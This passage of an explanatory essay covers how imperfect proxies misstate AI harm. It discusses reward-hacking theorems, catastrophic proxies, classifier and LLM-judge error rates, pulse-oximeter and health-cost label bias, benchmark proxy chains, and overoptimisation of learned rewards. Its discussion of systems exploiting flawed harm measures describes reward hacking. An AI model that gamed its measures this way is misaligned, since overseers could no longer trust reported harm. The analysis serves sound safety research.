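"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the condition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the attic is instead worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that scores all three equally never reverses the owner's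 ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies are safe only if the robot never acts at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise clean nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives these policies values of 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

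Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include all *stochastic* ones, which choose their actions with any probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is trivial, the true objective is trivial, or the two rank every policy identically. In their setting, a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so measured harm and actual harm both change at constant rates as those frequencies change. Unless the two always rise and fall together, some small shift in behaviour lowers one and raises the other, and the policies before and after it form a misranked pair.

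The same argument works for any set that contains a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. Examples are the set of all policies that score within some margin of the best and the set of all policies that are nearly but not completely predictable. A developer therefore cannot avoid the result by considering only good policies. A chat assistant normally picks its words partly at random, and training adjusts the probabilities in small steps, so the result is a serious obstacle to any claim that a proxy for harm preserves order.

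Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that such a set has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true objective. Their proof starts from the true objective and gradually changes its weights until two policies are about to swap places. At that point the two have equal scores, so the proxy ties them without reversing the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition, that the policies do not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. For example, if the only choices are two policies and an even mixture of them, a proxy that gives any two of the three the same score must give all three the same score.

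A developer who trains five candidate assistants and releases one chooses from a finite set, with ten pairs to compare. The theorem shows that some imperfect proxy would rank all ten pairs acceptably, but not that the developer's classifier is such a proxy. If it is, the developer has grounds to call the released assistant the least harmful of the five, which is a much weaker claim than saying it minimises harm.

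*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for proxies, and Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict. It treats a policy that scores badly but does a great deal of good the same as one that scores well but does damage, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find the first. It also counts reversals of any size. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

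*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a looser condition, which counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than some ε on both M and H. Any measure within e of harm for every policy meets this condition with ε = e, because the gaps in M and H in a reversal add up to at most 2e, so they can't both exceed e. The paper applies the condition to systems that plan using an imperfect model of the world, as an assistant might if its developer trained it on simulated users.

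Suppose harm at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most 0.001. If the system looks about ten steps ahead, the paper's rule of thumb allows reversals of up to about 0.1, or 1% of the greatest possible harm. If it looks a hundred steps ahead, the rule allows reversals of up to about 10, or 10% of the greatest possible harm over that longer period. A simulation that is accurate enough for short conversations may therefore be a poor basis for claims about long ones.

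### Why good average agreement is not enough

Developers often report a classifier's average agreement with human judges on a test set, but the 2e limit depends on the worst case. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only show that a learned score is accurate for data like the test data, and that optimising the score changes the data. The paper introduces ways to measure the distance between two reward functions that give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. But computing such a distance requires the true reward function, which developers don't have for harm.

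*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. It also shows that a learned reward can have a low average error and still produce a policy with high regret. Both can be true because a low average still allows a large error in a rare situation. If the average error on the test set is a, and the rarest situation makes up a share p of the test set, the error in that situation is at most a/p. Suppose p is one in a million and errors range from 0 to 1. An average error of 0.0001 then gives a limit of 100, which excludes nothing because errors can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in the rarest situation, the average would have to be below 0.0000001.

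*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad the outcome can be when a proxy is almost always right. People assign each of a finite set of possible states of the world a value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best imaginable, and a trained system assigns its own values. The system's trainers can guarantee only a *proxy condition*, that the two values differ in at most a share β of the states. The system then optimises its own values, and as its power grows, the probability that the world ends up in one of the states it scores highest approaches 1.

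A proxy is *catastrophic* if this process drives the expected human value down to that of the worst state, for every way of optimising that fits the description and whatever the initial probabilities of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people do not value all states equally, and value no state at 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, the system's values cannot differ from the human ones in any state. Otherwise, the system's values can be 1 for the state that people value least and correct for every other state. The least-valued state is then the only one with the highest score, so the system steers towards it.

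Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches.

| What the trains do | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system causes the crash even though three of the four values are exactly right. With 20 switches, there are 1,048,576 possible settings, and the system could have the right value for more than 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst.

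The theorem assumes that no state has the full value of 1. That may be true of how people value states of the world, but it matters for harm because a great many replies do no harm at all. Cross and colleagues' second theorem covers cases where some states have the full value of 1 and people assign at least three different values overall. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If both trains going straight on were worth 1.0, the system would need at least two wrong values out of four for its proxy to be catastrophic.

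This is only partly reassuring, because the definition calls a measure catastrophic only if every way of optimising it leads to disaster. Suppose a classifier mistakenly gives one deadly reply the same top score as a million harmless ones. The classifier isn't catastrophic by this definition, because a system optimising it could choose a harmless reply, but the system could also choose the deadly one.

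Cross and colleagues show that, in a version of their model with continuously varying states, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the proxy condition is, because the system's values can have a thin spike at the worst state. They call this construction "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with human values under a strong proxy condition. Their theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and their model includes none.

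They also describe a failure that can occur without a spike. Suppose the system accounts for everything people care about but gives those things different weights. A restaurant's purchasing system might count both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weight the number of meals so heavily that it sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

A measure can detect every case of harm and still select the more harmful system if it weights the harms wrongly. Suppose dangerous advice does 2 units of harm and an unhelpful refusal does 1, but the measure reverses these weights. Assistant A gives dangerous advice in 1,000 conversations and refuses unhelpfully in 10,000, while assistant B gives dangerous advice in 8,000 and refuses unhelpfully in 1,000. A does 12,000 units of harm and B does 17,000, but the measure scores A at 21,000 and B at 10,000, so it selects B.

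### Staying close to known behaviour

A developer can obtain a more useful guarantee by limiting how far training may move the assistant from a *reference policy*, such as the version already in use. *Correlated Proxies* develops this approach, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a worst-case limit for it. The assumption is that the proxy and the true objective have a known correlation r when the reference policy is acting. If both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, with higher scores meaning less harm, then

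true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is the improvement in the proxy, and D measures how much behaviour has changed. D is the sum, over every kind of behaviour, of the squared change in its share divided by its old share.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5. If D is 0.3, the true objective improves by at least 0.27. If D is 1.25, the lower bound is −0.2, so the assistant may have become more harmful. If the assistant starts doing something the reference policy never did, the old share is zero, so D is infinite and there is no guarantee. The milder wording would be such a case if the original assistant never used it. This agrees with the result about stochastic policies, since the proxy can still misrank policies close to the reference, but the formula limits how much worse the true objective can get. The formula can guarantee only that the new assistant improves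 on the old one, and the new assistant may still be far from the least harmful one available.

### Guarantees from generalisation

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single measure with a large collection of specific requirements. Each requirement has a way of scoring behaviour, a set of situations in which to score it, and a threshold for an acceptable average score. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary roads and another rare hazards. The car must then meet the threshold for hazards however well it drives on ordinary roads. With a single average score, better driving on ordinary roads could make up for hitting something in an emergency, because hazards are too rare to affect the average much.

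The developer trains the system on some requirements and then tests whether it also meets others drawn from the same source. This extends a standard question in learning theory, whether success on training examples carries over to new ones.

In their simplest test, the developer freezes the system, draws n new requirements at random, checks each on k new examples, and accepts the system only if it passes every check. For a 95% chance of rejecting any system that breaks more than 5% of all requirements by more than 5 percentage points, n = 120 and k = 139 are enough, or 16,680 examples in total. A check on 139 examples detects a breach of that size at least half the time. Each random requirement therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of leading to such a system's rejection, and the chance that the system passes all 120 checks is below 5%.

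Five percentage points is a wide margin for serious harms. An assistant allowed to give dangerous advice in at most 1% of certain conversations could give it in 6% and still be within the margin. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point raises k to 13,863 and the total to more than 1.6 million examples.

This test avoids the hardest part of the 2e argument because it examines one finished system, so the scores need not be accurate for every policy that training might have chosen. But the developer learns only that the system probably meets most requirements, not that it does the least possible harm. The guarantee also holds only if the requirements are drawn independently and the developer has finalised the system beforehand. If the developer uses the system's failures to improve it, the next test needs new requirements or an analysis that accounts for reusing the old ones.

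Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that trains a system repeatedly, each time putting more weight on the requirements that earlier versions met least well. The final system picks one of the trained versions at random each time it acts. They prove that this system meets every training requirement, with high probability, under two strong assumptions. One is that some single policy meets essentially all the requirements by a margin. This could easily fail for harm, as when one requirement forbids stating the lethal dose of a painkiller and another forbids refusing a worried parent who asks for that dose. The other assumption is that each round of training comes close to the best possible result for the current weights. Even if both assumptions hold, the number of rounds their theorem shows to be enough is 24,933 for 120 requirements, 95% confidence and a net margin of 0.1.

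The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. When success on those requirements carries over to new ones is what the paper calls "the principal question left open".

These guarantees are all relative to the source of the requirements. Someone has to decide which requirements belong in it and how often each should come up, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many near-duplicates could leave important aspects of a task uncovered. Each requirement also needs its own measure to score behaviour. If the same classifier scores all 120 requirements, an assistant that has learned the milder wording could pass them all while its advice remains as harmful as before.

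## How measurement error and proxy choice misstate harm

The guarantees above all need some limit on how wrong the measure can be. A classifier can be wrong in two ways, by missing harmful replies and by flagging harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. If r is the true share of harmful replies, then

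flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term is the harmful replies that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. Most replies are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the correct flags. If 5,000 replies in a million are harmful, a classifier that gets 1% of its verdicts wrong at random catches 4,950 of them but also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. The total is 14,900 flags, about three times the number of harmful replies.

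Random errors in a ruler's readings tend to cancel out, but random mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts do so only if misses and false alarms are equally numerous. Here there are 199 false alarms for every miss, so random mistakes about single replies add up to a systematic error in the monthly figure.

### Errors that differ between systems

A systematic error need not spoil a comparison. If the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for two assistants, the formula can be rearranged as

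flagged share = (1 − specificity) + r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier has the same error rates for two assistants and flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones, the share of replies it flags rises linearly with the share that are harmful. The more harmful assistant therefore gets flagged more often, but the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Suppose assistant A does harm in 0.5% of its replies and assistant B in 0.8%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% for both. It flags 1.445% of A's replies and 1.712% of B's, so B does harm 60% more often than A but is flagged only 18% more often.

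Error is *differential* when sensitivity or specificity differs between the systems or groups being compared. For example, system B's bad advice might be calmer in tone, so the classifier detects only half of B's harmful replies.

| Per million replies | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful replies flagged | 4,500 | 4,000 |
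| Harmless replies flagged | 9,950 | 9,920 |
| All flags | 14,450 (1.445%) | 13,920 (1.392%) |

B now looks safer than A, although it does more harm. The classifier would have to catch about 57% of B's harmful replies for the flags to rank the two correctly. Only 31% of A's flagged replies and 29% of B's are actually harmful, so someone who read a sample of flagged replies from each would notice little difference.

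Collecting more data makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 10,000 replies from each assistant, chance variation is larger than the gap between the flagged shares, and A gets more flags than B only about 62% of the time. With a million replies from each, A gets more flags about 99.9% of the time, and a standard significance test would then support the wrong ranking.

The same arithmetic explains the milder wording in the earlier comparison, which had 20,000 harmful replies per million and 10,000 flags. If the classifier's specificity for that assistant is 99%, 9,800 of the flags are false alarms, so it catches only 200 of the 20,000 harmful replies. An assistant that did no harm at all would also get 10,000 flags. The classifier would therefore give the developer's June figure of 1% both for a harmless assistant and for one whose harm it almost never detects. A developer who knew the sensitivity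 and specificity for each assistant could usually solve the formula for r, but estimating them requires cases that more trusted judges have assessed.

### Oxygen readings in Black and white patients

Hospital researchers have measured differential error in pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and use light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors often use the reading to adjust a patient's oxygen supply. A laboratory test on arterial blood is more accurate but more invasive.

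In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared patients' oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%, they counted how often the blood test showed less than 88%, which they considered hidden low oxygen.

| Low oxygen despite an oximeter reading of 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
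| Intensive care units in 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and cardiovascular condition hardly changed them.

These percentages are the share of apparently acceptable readings that were wrong, not one minus the sensitivity, so they would be higher in a group with more low oxygen even if the oximeter worked equally well for everyone. But the same study also found, using a measure that does not depend on how common low oxygen is, that oximeters were worse at telling low oxygen from adequate oxygen in Black patients. When one reading was taken at low oxygen and one at adequate oxygen, the low-oxygen reading was the lower of the two 84% of the time in Black patients and 89% of the time in white patients.

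Later studies separate systematic from random error more clearly. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* analysed 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 children. On average, the oximeter read 4.3 percentage points too high in Black children and 3.5 points too high in white children. The standard deviation of the errors was 5.0 points in both groups, so the difference was in the systematic error. The oximeter missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. In American veterans' hospitals, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found both greater bias and worse precision in Black patients. Even when a recent blood test had matched the oximeter well, a later normal reading was less reliable evidence of normal oxygen in Black patients than in white patients.

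The problem also affects other groups. The review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* reports estimates by Henry and colleagues that the probability of hidden low oxygen was 6.2% for Black patients, 6.6% for both Asian and American Indian patients, and 3.6% for white patients.

*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's device, points out that Sjoding and colleagues pooled oximeters from several manufacturers, as nearly all the recent hospital studies did. Their results therefore describe the mixture of devices that hospitals were using, but can't show how large the error is for any particular model. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but finds too little evidence for firm conclusions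 about differences in clinical outcomes.

A hospital that measured harm by counting low-oxygen episodes on its oximeters would undercount them, especially among Black patients. If it compared two wards with different proportions of Black patients, it could mistake the more dangerous ward for the safer one.

### Error rates of language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model to classify replies as harmful or harmless. Researchers check the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of replies. They usually emphasise the percentage of replies on which the two agree, but this single number combines misses and false alarms.

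*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with human safety experts on 234 of 270 responses, or 86.7%. It flagged 10 responses that the experts considered safe and missed 26 that they considered harmful. The paper lists these as a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but both percentages are shares of all 270 responses. The paper states that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, which implies that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 were safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

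The recalculation affects what the paper can conclude. The paper treats its results as lower bounds on how often the tested models give harmful responses, because the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. This holds for the sample, where 72% of responses were harmful. But if 20% of a model's responses were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would flag 28% as harmful. With these error rates, the judge understates harm only when more than half of the responses are harmful.

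Other judges make mostly one kind of mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make models that process audio refuse dangerous requests, compared a judge with people on 500 samples. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If those rates held for the original chat assistant, with its 20,000 harmful replies per million, the judge would catch about 19,700 of them and raise about 134,000 false alarms. There would probably be far fewer false alarms in practice, because ordinary conversation contains fewer borderline cases than a safety test. So a specificity estimated on a safety test may be badly wrong for everyday use.

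In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused a request, then explained why it was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge marked the response harmful because of its topic. This judge would therefore make an assistant that explains its refusals look more harmful than one that refuses curtly. *SARSteer* infers that its method is more beneficial than the judge's verdicts indicate, which is plausible if the method produces more of these explained refusals.

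High agreement can also conceal a very poor specificity. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a judge of harmful replies from AI counsellors against two experts. Depending on which expert, or which combination of their verdicts, served as the reference, the judge caught 91.5 to 95.2% of harmful replies and agreed with the reference on 77.9 to 86.8% of cases. But *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa is

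κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, an expert considers 85 of 100 counselling replies harmful. The judge flags 80 of those and also 9 of the 15 harmless replies. It agrees with the expert on 86 replies and catches 94% of the harmful ones, much as in *MHSafeEval*. But because both flag most replies, they would agree on about 77 by chance, so kappa is only 0.38. The judge wrongly flags 60% of the harmless replies, which a developer would notice only by looking at those replies separately.

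Errors also vary between judges and between types of harm. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, found that three judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 under one set of instructions and 20 to 1 under another. Giving it examples reduced the ratio to about 5 to 1. Another judge raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. If a developer replaced Fanar with that judge between January and June, the share of responses flagged as violations could rise even though the assistant had not changed.

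*UDHRBench* also found that one judge's built-in safety filter refused to assess some responses, disproportionately those that violated human rights. Leaving out the unassessed responses would therefore make a system look safer.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges agreed with human raters 62 to 71% of the time overall. Agreement was below 60% for every judge on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. A judge with such uneven accuracy could produce the reversal between A and B, even if it treated both assistants the same within each subject, if B's harms fell mainly in subjects where the judge misses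 more.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. Two judges and three people rated the severity of 80 examples on a five-point scale. For the models' written reasoning, a judge and a person gave the same rating 84.7% of the time, while two people did so 80.9% of the time. This supports using a judge in place of a single human annotator for that kind of material. However, the difference is about three examples out of 80, and people who agree with one another may all have missed the same harm.

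Combining judges helps to some extent. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority verdict of five models with that of three people on 500 samples. The two agreed about harmfulness in 89.6% of cases (kappa 0.78). The paper attributes most of the remaining disagreement to ambiguous cases, since the people did not always agree with one another either. Voting can cancel mistakes that models make independently, but it would not correct a mistake that all five share, such as overlooking calmly worded bad advice.

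### An accurate reading of the wrong quantity

Even a measure with no measurement error can misstate harm if it tracks the wrong quantity. The best-documented case is that of American health-care models that rank patients by predicted cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such model used across the country. They obtained its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with later health records, covering 2013 to 2015, for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

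The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for a programme of extra care, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared what happened to Black and white patients with the same score.

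| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost with nearly equal accuracy for Black and white patients, but it was badly biased as a measure of need. At the enrolment threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score.

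The two results are compatible because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had medical costs that averaged $1,801 less per year than those of White patients. Every patient in the study had insurance, but transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors can still prevent people from getting care. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that a model that predicts costs accurately must therefore be biased about health.

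To show how large the disparity was, they simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the model was meant to predict, so it measures the size of the disparity rather than a result a real model could achieve.

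In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. They trained new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's group. A hospital that judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would therefore have preferred the cost model, even though it was more biased.

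Doctors corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised their share to 29.2%.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Someone has to diagnose a condition before it appears in a record, so this measure may understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor. It is still much closer to the programme's purpose than cost is.

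*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a standard example of *label bias*, in which a model learns a quantity that differs systematically from the one that matters. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* claims that a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a proxy. That is true of a test that checks only whether the score predicts cost, or whether cost and illness rise together. But Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with another conventional test, which compared how ill patients in different groups were at the same score.

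Complaints about a chat assistant could misstate harm in the same way. Suppose the complaint form is only in English, and 10% of harmed English speakers complain, compared with 2% of other harmed users. One version of the assistant harms 1,000 people in each group and receives 100 + 20 = 120 complaints. The next version harms 500 English speakers and 2,000 others, and receives 50 + 40 = 90 complaints. Every complaint is recorded, but the total falls by a quarter while the number of people harmed rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

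### Chains of proxies in AI safety tests

AI safety tests often stack one proxy on another. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, might record how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The refusal rate stands for the model's behaviour with real users, which in turn stands for harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, and propose connecting refusals to actual use with a simple calculation:

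calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the frequency of each type of request comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between users and chatbots.

Two of the four results in the paper's main table do not follow from the formula. The table below converts the results to cases per million requests.

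| Type of request | Refusal rate in the main table | Share of requests | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

The appendix to the same paper explains the discrepancy. It gives refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, so the refusal rates and results for the two categories are swapped in the main table, but their frequencies are not. With the appendix's refusal rates, the results are about 1,200 for violence and 11,500 for sexual content, which means the wrong category is listed as the most frequent in the main table.

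The corrected figures still support Yu and colleagues' main point. The model refuses 81% to 98% of requests, depending on the category, so the categories look fairly similar on the benchmark. Yet it would answer about a thousand times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, mainly because users make far more sexual requests.

The absolute numbers are much less reliable, because the frequencies come from a classifier. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, obtained them with OpenAI's Moderation tool and also ran a second classifier, Detoxify. Moderation flagged 6.05% of users' messages as toxic and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. If all the messages flagged by either classifier were toxic, Moderation caught at most 58% of the toxic messages.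 *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes another collection of conversations, gives examples that an earlier version of Moderation missed, including a request for a story involving rape.

The choice of conversations affects the result even more. WildChat offered free access to chatbots without an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to make requests anonymously. In ShareGPT, another collection that Zhao and colleagues analysed with the same tool, Moderation classified 0.08% of the material as sexual, compared with 5.93% in WildChat. Using the ShareGPT figure in the formula reduces the result for sexual content from about 11,500 per million to 155. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and say they are not trying to estimate risk precisely.

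The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. A non-refusal is not necessarily harmful. For example, a model that responds to a message about self-harm with sympathy and a helpline number has not refused. Much of the sexual content might be fiction that harms nobody. The category with the highest calibrated frequency could therefore contribute the least harm.

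Yu and colleagues accept that frequency leaves out severity, and they include more factors in a worked example about copyright. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to circumvent a model's restrictions (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.65 million) and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They note that nobody has a reliable figure for how many of those queries concern copyright.

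The award figure is another source of error. Calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average of all awards, but $31,591 is the average on a logarithmic scale, which gives much less weight to very large awards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the estimate rises to roughly $180,000 a year. More generally, if five inputs are multiplied together and each could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243.

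A longer chain can also change what the result measures. Yu and colleagues tested current models on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the threshold for "good" 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because ChatGPT was estimated to have 59% of this use and Claude 3%. A health authority deciding where to act first could sensibly use the burden estimate, but a parent choosing between the two models would learn more from the 12.5% rate.

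Both figures depend on another model's ratings of the replies. That model gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, and they disagreed mainly when the expert inferred a meaning the words did not state.

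## What happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure

The errors described so far can exist before anyone tries to lower the measured harm. Trying to lower it adds another problem, because the search will find both policies that do little harm and policies whose harm the measure misses. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system searches for outcomes that score well on the measure. It is weak when a developer picks whichever of two assistants scores better, and strong when training adjusts one assistant millions of times to improve its score.

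### Selecting among noisy readings

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of the chat assistant, and each does harm in 1.0% of its replies. The measure has no systematic error, but its random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, roughly that of an estimate from 10,000 replies. On average, the lowest of the 100 readings will be about 0.75%. A developer who releases that version and quotes its reading will claim to have cut harm by a quarter, even though all the versions are equally harmful. With 10,000 versions, the lowest reading would average about 0.6%. A second, independent reading of the chosen version would average 1.0%.

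If the versions do differ in harm, part of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much. Rewritten for harm, with bell curves for both harm and noise and a noise that averages zero, their formula is

expected harm = average harm + (reading − average harm) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true harm across the versions and N is the variance of the noise. If true harm also has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the lowest of 100 readings is about 0.65%, and the version behind it has an expected harm of about 0.82%. Half of the apparent gain is real.

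Under this formula, a lower reading always means lower expected harm. With this kind of noise, a system chosen for its low reading tends to be more harmful than the reading suggests, but it is never expected to be more harmful than an average system.

That changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a standard precaution in training, a penalty on how far the new policy moves from the original one. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*,

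KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of reply y before and after training. If the errors in the score are *light-tailed*, so that large ones become rare very quickly, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original.

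Suppose, for example, that the assistant's replies receive a safety score that is too high by more than t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion replies. If training makes such replies occur once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 and the other 999 in every thousand replies are no better than before. If the errors had a light tail, with probability e^(−t) instead of 1/t³, a once-in-a-trillion error would be about 28, and the same change would raise the average score by only 0.03.

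Kwa and colleagues tested some reward models, which are learned scores of this type, and found errors consistent with light tails. They warn that heavy tails are common in real applications and could appear in future scores. A yes-or-no flag cannot fail in this way, since no single verdict can be wrong by more than one. But the flags still failed on the milder wording, without any extreme error, because the classifier repeatedly missed the same thing.

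### Features the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examined measures that omit something people care about. They describe the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, and assume the following:

- True utility is continuous and rises with every feature.
- Every feature uses up a limited resource, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls.
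- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every feature it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest value the resource allows.

They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted feature a little without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resource to raise a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

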